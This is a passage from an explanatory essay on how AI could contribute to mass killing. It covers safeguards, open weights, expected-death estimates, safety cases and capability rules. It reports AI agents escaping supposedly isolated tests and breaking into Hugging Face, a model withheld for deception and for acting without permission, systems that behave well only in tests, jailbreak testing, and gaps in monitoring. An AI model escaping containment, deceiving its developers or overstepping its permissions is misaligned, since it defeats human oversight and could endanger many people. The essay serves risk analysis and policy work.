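Anyone who has a private copy of the weights avoids the first three barriers altogether.

### A weak system connected to weapons

A program needs very little intelligence to kill people if it controls a weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the British aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had little time to question the classification.

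A similar mistake in a nuclear warning system could be far worse. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war, since Soviet leaders would probably have wanted confirmation from radar.

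A warning system that checks the sky once a minute and mistakes something harmless for an attack once in ten million checks would raise a false alarm about every 19 years. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on a country with such a system, so every alarm to date has been false. If the software could also fire the missiles, even simple software could kill as many people as the whole arsenal could, which is billions on the highest estimates of nuclear famine.

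Better AI might reduce false alarms, or give leaders a few more minutes by analysing the data faster. But developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so it would have to learn from simulations. People may also come to trust a system that is nearly always right, which could make them less likely to question a false alarm the way Petrov did.

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

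The statement by the United States, Britain and France covers the information that leaders receive as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the one by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a warning produced and summarised by an AI, and no way to check it, would still satisfy the narrower promise if he made the decision himself. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections. They make a fully automatic launch less likely, but they offer much less protection against a leader ordering a launch because of a false warning from an AI.

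### A strong system connected to nothing

A superintelligent model on a computer in a sealed room, with no network and no users, would kill nobody, however capable it was. It would also be useless, and the company that paid for it would want answers that people can act on. An engineer could inspect a short answer before using it, but might have to take a million lines of code or the design of a new drug partly on trust.

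The room also isolates only the copy inside it. A model is a file, and a thief who copied the file could connect it to anything. A very capable model therefore remains a danger even when disconnected, unlike a warning system, which nobody would gain much by stealing.

People can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems that the testers believed were closed to them (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). A developer that relies on isolation therefore has to test the isolation as carefully as the model, and keep testing it as the model gets better at breaking into computers.

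### From missing capability to safeguards

A developer can argue that its model is safe because the model couldn't do serious harm, or because safeguards would prevent it. Leading companies moved from the first argument to the second in 2025, according to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They had previously said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities in biology. Anthropic stopped relying on that claim for its strongest model in May, with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT Agent, as did Google DeepMind and xAI in August for their most powerful models.

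All four companies now said that these models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons. From then on, their case for safety depended on filters stopping extremists from getting dangerous help through the companies' own services, and on security stopping them from stealing the weights and running the models without filters.

The evidence for these barriers was uneven. According to the post, Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable outlines of their filters and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its own, and xAI's model still answered some direct questions about a chemical weapon. On security, Anthropic said it was highly protected against organised criminals, but its standard did not cover employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. This was a serious gap,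 according to the post, because hackers can often get in through an employee's account.

These judgements are more than a year old, and the companies have changed their safeguards since. But the post also identified a weakness that better filters would not remove. At the time, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. This is understandable because one company's filters achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere, but it means the least careful developer could lower the standard for the others.

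Saying that a model might be dangerous was more honest than claiming without good evidence that it was harmless. It also changed the risk, because a model that depends on filters can become dangerous when they fail, even if the model itself hasn't changed. If the model lacked the capability, it would stay harmless in that respect even if someone stole it.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers to detect requests about computer attacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the safeguards on computer attacks, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of people who defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure.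 Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove only the biology and chemistry classifiers.

Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that never involved the older model. On Anthropic's tests of computer attacks, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody was trying to evade them. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks.

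The two products have the same capability but pose different risks of misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. The risk from misalignment may differ less. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and said that the result for Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. Filters that recognise dangerous topics may do little to stop an AI from misbehaving during an ordinary task.

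Anthropic also did something close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had treated as impractical. Fable 5 passes most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow list of questions about weapons was enough. This is less drastic than refusing, since users still get an answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Part of Fable 5's safety therefore still depends on the weaker model's limited ability.

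Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could withdraw the model. It suspended access to both products after the launch and later restored it.

Restricting the full model to trusted users can concentrate power in their hands. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that people with a complete model would have far more power than people with a limited service, and that companies would gain an advantage even over the governments trying to regulate them. This matters for mass killing because states and other institutions can intend deaths too. Anthropic chose its first Mythos 5 users for defensive work and is expanding access in consultation with the US government. That protects well against a lone extremist, but would do little to stop a trusted institution that decided to use the model for killing.

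### When anyone can have the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of these controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that developers can then no longer monitor use, ban people, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may help a little, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

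The institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The gap was smaller on short tasks than in simulations of long attacks. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a different cyber index.

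Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had been four months behind on average in general capabilities since January. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models it was compared with.

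The lag is roughly how long a closed model's safeguards can delay the spread of its abilities. If it stayed at six or seven months, an open model would match Mythos 5 at computer attacks around the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Its measurements also don't cover the lag in biology. Somebody working at home may have to wait longer, since the largest open models need expensive hardware. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

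The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their best models, and some are becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. The Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that it would approve online access to a model separately from the release of its weights. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek plans to test the model with the online service's protections switched off, which is closer to how someone who downloaded it could run it.

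Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Companies can run such models privately, and researchers can study their internals. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI for its own use, a danger that exists whether or not the weights are published.

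Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), write that "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". This is true, since publishing a model that can't help anyone kill adds little danger. But a company can't undo publishing a dangerous one. It could withdraw a closed model the next day, but once the weights are public, preventing harm depends on the remaining barriers.

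### Defences outside the AI

Society built most of those remaining barriers for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting defences at the point where an attacker has to use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, and work equally well against open and closed models.

In biology, one such point is the purchase of DNA. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop a design on a computer from becoming a physical organism. But no database is complete, and when the Forum published its brief, the law did not require screening and some companies didn't do it, so an attacker might look for a company that didn't screen. The Forum also suggests licensing or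 auditing automated laboratories that carry out experiments for remote customers, which could matter more as AI reduces the need for hands-on skill.

Disease surveillance can greatly reduce the number of deaths from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows sixteenfold in 20 days, so a health service that detects it 20 days earlier has one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with and more time to isolate patients and develop a vaccine. The benefit is smaller if the disease reaches many countries before anyone notices it, as it might after a deliberate release in several places.

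The equivalent for infrastructure is hardening, which means keeping critical machinery off public networks, storing spare parts, and training staff to run the equipment by hand. Installing security updates quickly also matters. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A company that takes months to install updates is much more exposed to such a model than one that takes a day. Some organisations can't move quickly. A critic of open weights told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

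Many of these measures would be worth having even without AI, since epidemics and power cuts happen anyway. They also work against dangers that no test of a model has detected. But they are expensive and need maintenance everywhere, including in countries with no AI industry and little money for public health. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to pay some of the cost, because developers profit from the beneficial uses of AI, but know of no legal way to make them do so.

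## When capability becomes risk

Defences cost money, so somebody has to judge how dangerous a capable system really is. Defence analysts have long used a simple formula for such judgements, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer:

*Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

The formula multiplies the two estimates, so the perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, proposed reducing states' capability by having them hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the threat ended instead when the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent disappeared. But Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and Western governments were worrying about them again after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

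Singer's formula measures how threatening somebody looks, which can differ greatly from how dangerous they are. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have gone very differently if British leaders had understood Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. An AI that hid a plan to kill people would look harmless under Singer's formula.

### Counting expected deaths

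To estimate the danger itself, we need probabilities instead of impressions. We also need to include access, which Singer's formula leaves out. AI could contribute to a mass killing in several ways, or pathways. For each pathway, multiply four numbers, then add up the results:

*Expected deaths = the sum, over all pathways, of (chance of an attempt × chance of access × chance of success × deaths that follow)*

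Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The chance of access, for example, is the chance that someone who makes an attempt can get what they need. For unintended deaths, the chance that something goes wrong replaces the chance of an attempt.

The table works through three pathways for a single year. All the numbers are invented.

| Pathway | Attempt | Access | Success | Deaths that follow | Expected deaths |
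|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group with help from AI | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1 million | 100 |
| A state at war | 1% | 50% | 20% | 10 million | 10,000 |
| An AI acting on its own | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Total | | | | | 11,100 |

If developers could guarantee that an AI acting on its own would never get access to anything dangerous, the 1% in the bottom pathway would become zero. So would that pathway's expected deaths, however capable the AI was. The total would fall only to 10,100, because the guarantee doesn't affect the other pathways. The total would be zero only if every pathway had at least one factor equal to zero.

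The total is an average, so it is a poor guide to any one year. On these numbers, the chance that any of the three disasters occurs is about 0.11%, and in almost every year nobody would die. The total also depends heavily on guesses. If the chance that an AI makes an attempt were 1% instead of 0.1%, that pathway would account for 10,000 expected deaths, and nobody has a way to determine which percentage is more accurate.

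### Where the multiplication misleads

Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. Which factors matter depends on the pathway. A person can do severe harm with an AI that has little autonomy, so a formula that always multiplied by autonomy would give a low score to a serious danger. Treating each pathway separately answers much of this objection, but estimates within a pathway can still be misleading if people make them one at a time.

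The factors can depend on one another. In the table, an AI acting on its own has a 1% chance of access, which might be a fair estimate for a system that can use only what people give it. A more capable system could break into computers or persuade people to help, so its access would depend partly on its skill. If its chances of access and success both rose to 50%, the expected deaths from that pathway would increase from 1,000 to 250,000, even if the AI were no more likely to make an attempt. There is some precedent for this, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated.

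Greater capability can also make the estimate of intent less reliable, because a test that finds no harmful intent is weaker evidence about a system that can hide its aims. The other risk factors increase at the same time.

Running many copies of one model creates another difficulty, because they can all fail at once. Imagine that 1,000 power companies each use an AI with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten companies will have one, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If they all use the same model, with the same hidden fault, there could be a 1% chance that they all fail together. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, so it doesn't show how much worse a simultaneous failure would be. Ten companies in trouble can borrow engineers from the other 990, but if all 1,000 fail at once, none can spare engineers to help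 the others.

The same problem affects safeguards. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 100, together they will miss one in 10,000, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If they always miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. It also describes using teams of OpenAI's strongest models to look for ways out of the sealed environments where the company trains models. That is a sensible use of their skill, but the test could miss a way out if the testing models share a blind spot, or an unwanted aim, with the model inside.

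### People who can and people who want to

Mass killing by an individual or small group requires somebody who has both the ability and the motive. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, argues that the two have seldom met in one person and that AI could change this. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To cause destruction on a large scale, a person needs both the ability and the motive.
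2. Few people have the ability, and those who do are probably less likely than others to have the motive.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could give the ability to almost anyone.
4. The people with the motive would then have the ability too.
5. There may be many such people, so sooner or later one of them will probably act.

He supports the second premise by arguing that someone able to cause an epidemic is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" might want to kill a great many people but lack the skill and patience.

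An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a country has ten million adults, of whom 1,000 can carry out a mass killing and 100 have the motive. If ability and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, so there is roughly a 1% chance that the country contains such a person. If able people are a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, the expected number drops to 0.001. Suppose also that a person with both has a one in 1,000 chance of making an attempt each year.

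| Situation | Expected people with both | Chance of an attempt within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, ability and motive unrelated | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| No AI, able people ten times less likely to have the motive | 0.001 | 0.001% |
| AI gives the ability to one in 100 of those with the motive | About 1 | 1% |
| AI gives the ability to everyone with the motive | 100 | 63% |

If an AI helped just one in 100 of the people with the motive, an attempt would still be about 1,000 times as likely as in the case where able people rarely want to kill. An AI can therefore greatly increase the risk without making anyone more violent. Imperfect safeguards are also valuable, since a filter that stopped 99 of the 100 would cut the chance of an attempt from 63% to 1%.

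The second premise has some historical support. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs and avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Such people are rare, and neither man used a weapon that spreads from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo had motive, money and trained staff, but it killed far fewer people than it intended.

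The third premise is much less certain. Amodei writes that measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial with 153 beginners gave a lower estimate, though it was too small to rule out a doubling. Even a tripling would leave most beginners far from success. The argument holds only if AI can guide an ordinary person through the whole process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months. Amodei thinks models without safeguards are approaching this for people with a science or engineering degree outside biology, but nobody has published a test of the whole process.

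Amodei says the best objection is that people with the motive might not use the ability if they had it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It would also take months of patient work, even with an AI explaining every step. He replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have spent a long time preparing. He would bet against an attack happening right after one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious across millions of people and several years.

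The objection is stronger than "flimsy" suggests. If the yearly chance of an attempt in the example were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the ten-year figure would fall from 63% to about 1%. Nobody knows the true rate, and the small number of past attempts doesn't establish it, because people who knew they lacked the ability had little reason to try.

If an AI acted on its own, ability and motive would be in the same system from the start. Amodei thinks that a very large number of AIs, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to, and that the important question is whether they would. He rejects the claim that training is bound to make them seek power, which he says mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. He also rejects the claim that they will simply do as they are told, because models pick up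 strange traits in training. His example is a model that decides it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat every other player. He sees a link between ability and decency in scientists, but it comes from their careers and from having a lot to lose, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in a machine.

### When capability is reason enough

Karnofsky thinks that an AI's ability to defeat humanity would be a reason to worry even before there was evidence that the AI had a motive. The formula for expected deaths can show when that is a good policy. Capability carries no risk if there is no chance of an attempt, but one can often decide on a precaution without knowing that chance precisely.

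Suppose an attack would kill a million people and has a 1% chance of success, and a precaution by developers would halve that chance. The precaution would save an average of 5,000 lives per attempt. If society would pay the price of the precaution to save five lives, the precaution is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attempt is above one in 1,000. People who disagree about intent, with one putting the chance of an attempt at 1% and another at 10%, can therefore still agree on the precaution.

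Four conditions make this kind of reasoning stronger. One is that nobody can verify intent. Guarding against everything an actor could do is wasteful when people can check its aims, but when they can't, a low estimate of intent may reflect only a lack of evidence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders make the related argument that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

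The risk also grows with the number of people who have access to such a system. If each person has a one in a million chance of making an attempt, the chance that at least one of ten people will try is about one in 100,000. Among ten million people, about ten attempts would be expected and at least one would be almost certain, even though nearly all of those people are harmless.

The case is even stronger if the harm is irreversible. Societies have made many technologies safer by learning from accidents, which works when the accidents are small enough to survive and repair. Waiting for clear evidence of intent is reasonable when the possible harm is small, but not if the first clear evidence would be a million deaths.

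Finally, the risk depends on whether defence is slower than attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. As an island, Britain could wait until an enemy's intentions were clear and still have time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and would already be in grave danger by then, so it had to react to smaller and more ambiguous signs.

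Amodei thinks that defence is harder than attack in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise testing, vaccines and treatment across whole populations. He is less worried about cyberattacks, partly because they are much less likely to kill as many people and partly because he sees some hope that defence can keep up.

These conditions can partly make up for one another. A single AI could justify precaution if it might kill billions and nobody could check its aims. Even all four conditions together are weak grounds for alarm if the maximum possible harm is low. Anyone with a car can drive it into a crowd, nobody checks drivers' intentions, the deaths are permanent, and the police usually arrive too late. Yet most societies accept this risk, with a few precautions such as bollards, because one car can kill only a limited number of people and cars are so useful.

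The evidence needed to justify a precaution also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Amodei says the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. A company can accept that expense on quite weak evidence about intent, but giving up the technology altogether would require much better evidence.

### Planning for capabilities, not intentions

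Military planners sometimes turn this reasoning into a general rule of planning for what others can do, not what they seem to intend. Nuclear weapons are a good test of the rule. Several states could each kill millions of people within hours, but other countries don't fear them all equally.

Wendt (1995) writes in *Constructing International Politics* that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea isn't. If capability were all that mattered, the British arsenal would be 100 times as threatening. Wendt's numbers are illustrative, since North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. States may even welcome another state becoming more capable. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other acquired more arms.

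Wendt also complains that some theorists treat the possibility of war as if it made war likely at any moment. "Possibility is not probability", he writes, giving the example that he walks to class even though he can't be certain he will be safe. The distinction applies equally to AI, so showing that a system could kill us doesn't show that it will.

But Wendt's confidence in Britain has a basis. Britain and the United States have been allies for generations, they share intelligence, and British submarines carry missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. All this would have been extremely hard to fake. Wendt's argument therefore gives people good reason not to fear a longtime ally, but much less reason to trust a new AI model, which has no such history.

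The rule also has a sensible defence. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, and that minds, values and governments change. Building or dismantling an arsenal takes years, while an election can change a country's intentions in a day. On this view, today's intentions are a fair guide to how worried to be today, but a planner should also have a plan in case they change. For AI, a similarly sudden change may come from a new version of the model, new instructions, or the theft of its weights.

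Nuclear-armed states also differ from most potential users of AI in that others can deter them. *Deterrence and Perception* explains that deterrence depends on how much harm each side thinks the other can do and how likely it thinks the other is to do it, and that it can go wrong if their beliefs differ. Someone who expects to die in his own attack has much less to lose than a state with cities and a population, and an AI with copies in many places might too. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that such a person or AI would show restraint.

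### The price of preparing for the worst

Preparing for everything a rival could do creates a problem that Jervis calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain thought it could only be meant for attack. Jervis calls this view half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how threatening their own fleet was.

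Jervis argues that reacting quickly to a rival's weapons harms a country mainly by sacrificing the benefits of cooperation and raising the danger of pointless arms races and wars, more than through the money it spends on its own weapons. Leaders who don't understand this think arming more is always the safe choice. They may also take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions, because they think an innocent country would have nothing to fear.

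Mistaking an aggressive state for a peaceful one can do as much harm as the reverse. Partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, British leaders were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted to keep the peace, and that it helped to destroy Europe. A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know which kind of rival it has.

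AI could produce the same dilemma. If a government can't tell why a rival is building powerful systems, it may hurry to build its own and test them less carefully. The rival then has a reason to hurry too. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China is close behind the United States in AI and has an autocratic government. An official in Beijing who read that passage might well conclude that China should move faster.

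Jervis describes some ways to reduce the problem. Inspections can relieve immediate fears and warn of new dangers, although they can't guarantee that a rival won't develop hostile aims later. States can also split a big agreement into a series of smaller ones, so that each side can see whether the other is keeping its word before it risks very much. Both methods may be harder to use with AI than with missiles, because software is easier to copy or hide than a missile silo.

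Some precautions avoid the dilemma almost entirely. Jervis observes that a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Disease surveillance, checks on DNA orders and spare parts for the power grid likewise make a country harder to hurt without helping it hurt others. Much more could be done in this area. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that included genetic material from a dangerous virus. A government that fears its rivals' capabilities could start with such precautions, which are useful even if it has misjudged its rivals.

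### Arguments that a system is safe

A developer that wants to release a capable model may have to show that the risk is acceptable. One way is to write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

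In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues divided the arguments in such a case into four kinds, which they called inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The first three correspond closely to the factors in the formula for expected deaths.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Factor it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Success | Testers miss an ability, or the system gains one later |
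| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Access, and success | Someone removes or gets around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It wouldn't try, although it could | Attempt | It behaves well only in tests |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe | None directly | The advisers are wrong or dishonest |

The advantage of an inability argument is that the developer doesn't need to know anything about intent. If a model can't carry out an essential step in causing mass casualties, it makes no difference whether the user is a doctor or a terrorist, or what the model itself is trying to do. That is why developers began with tests of dangerous capabilities. For the argument to hold, the tests must cover what a catastrophe would require, the testers must have got the best performance anyone could from the model, and the model must fail by a wide enough margin that new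 tools or further training won't soon change the result.

In 2025, leading companies stopped relying on the argument that their models are unable to do harm in biology. A developer that can't show this has to rely on control and trustworthiness, which are both harder to demonstrate.

OpenAI published its first guidelines for doing this in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Alerts should automatically pause a model's work before it leads to harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not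 the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aviation regulators expect a fault that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take some three billion hours without a failure, so engineers instead use the failure rates of individual parts to calculate how often the parts and their backups would all fail together. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI will deceive its developer, and copies of one model may be very bad backups for each other because they could all fail in the same way.

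By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. It acknowledged that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training it depends more on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet. When a model goes into wider use, people give it more access, and its alignment matters more. That order is reasonable, but it means the company relies most on a model's good behaviour when bad behaviour could do the most damage.

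Monitoring also takes time, so the problem of slow defence recurs here on a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert looks serious, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. A system could therefore have up to an hour after detection before anyone stopped it. The powerful AI that Amodei describes would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so it could do the equivalent of 10 to 100 hours of human work in that hour.

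A company can cancel a release because of how a model behaves, even if the model has no alarming new capability. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz praised the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wasn't sure that OpenAI's safety-case proposals would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. The cancelled release is encouraging evidence that a company will act on bad test results, though it is much less informative about a model that hides its deception well enough to pass the tests.

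### Rules for capabilities and rules for uses

Governments and companies can write rules that apply when a model reaches a certain level of capability or when somebody uses a model for a particular purpose.

Many developers' policies are of the first kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards can't manage the risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) describes applying such a policy. Early evidence that its model Astra might reach the company's highest level of capability in cyberattacks made work on safeguards more urgent throughout training. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI already required close monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement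 to every use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical capabilities. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and the tighter security caused significant delays.

The European Union's AI Act contains many rules about use. It places extra duties on AI in uses it considers high-risk, such as hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure, whether the system is advanced or simple. A rule about use would apply to a crude program that controls a weapon, which no capability threshold would cover. It also doesn't restrict the many people who use very capable models for harmless work, and regulators don't have to measure how capable a system is.

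Rules on how AI is used work badly when regulators can't see the use. A terrorist won't register his project as high-risk. An AI that breaks out of a test has no approved use, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any customer had used the model. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, though military uses are among the most likely to kill a lot of people.

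Rules based on a model's capability depend on good measurements. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set limit. They propose basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the limit. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them.

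Some laws determine which models they cover by the amount of computing used in training rather than by capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's and the EU's definitions, which both depend largely on computing. Computing is easier to measure than capability, but it is a rough substitute because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

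Each kind of rule also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out, or admitting, that it applies to them. A developer that faces expensive duties above a capability threshold may not try very hard to find out whether its model has crossed it. A company that faces duties for a high-risk use may describe the use as something else. Outside testers can help with the first problem and inspectors with the second.

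Chin treats a model's dangerous capabilities as a hazard, or potential source of harm, because the same capabilities may do good. Harm occurs if an event such as the release of a weapon follows. He notes that the management of risks beyond the model itself is less mature. Rules about capability are meant to contain the hazard, while rules about use are meant to prevent the event. Which is better depends on how much warning there is between the hazard and the event. A rule about use suits an AI that a hospital or a power company plans to install, because regulators have time to inspect it and can order changes if it works badly. But if a model could help someone cause an epidemic, the first visible use might be the epidemic itself, so the rule has to apply earlier.

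A ban on letting any AI launch nuclear weapons should cover even the simplest program, while a very capable model may need strict security even if nobody plans to connect it to a weapon.

Any rule that slows careful companies also has to deal with less careful ones. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards, and that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. The situation resembles what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, and each would prefer that, but a hunter who fears that the others will leave has a reason to chase a rabbit instead. They will all keep cooperating if each is confident that the others will stay.

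Amodei fears a harder problem, a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company saves money by removing its classifiers whether or not its competitors keep theirs. Trust between companies doesn't solve this, so someone has to make removing classifiers unprofitable. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
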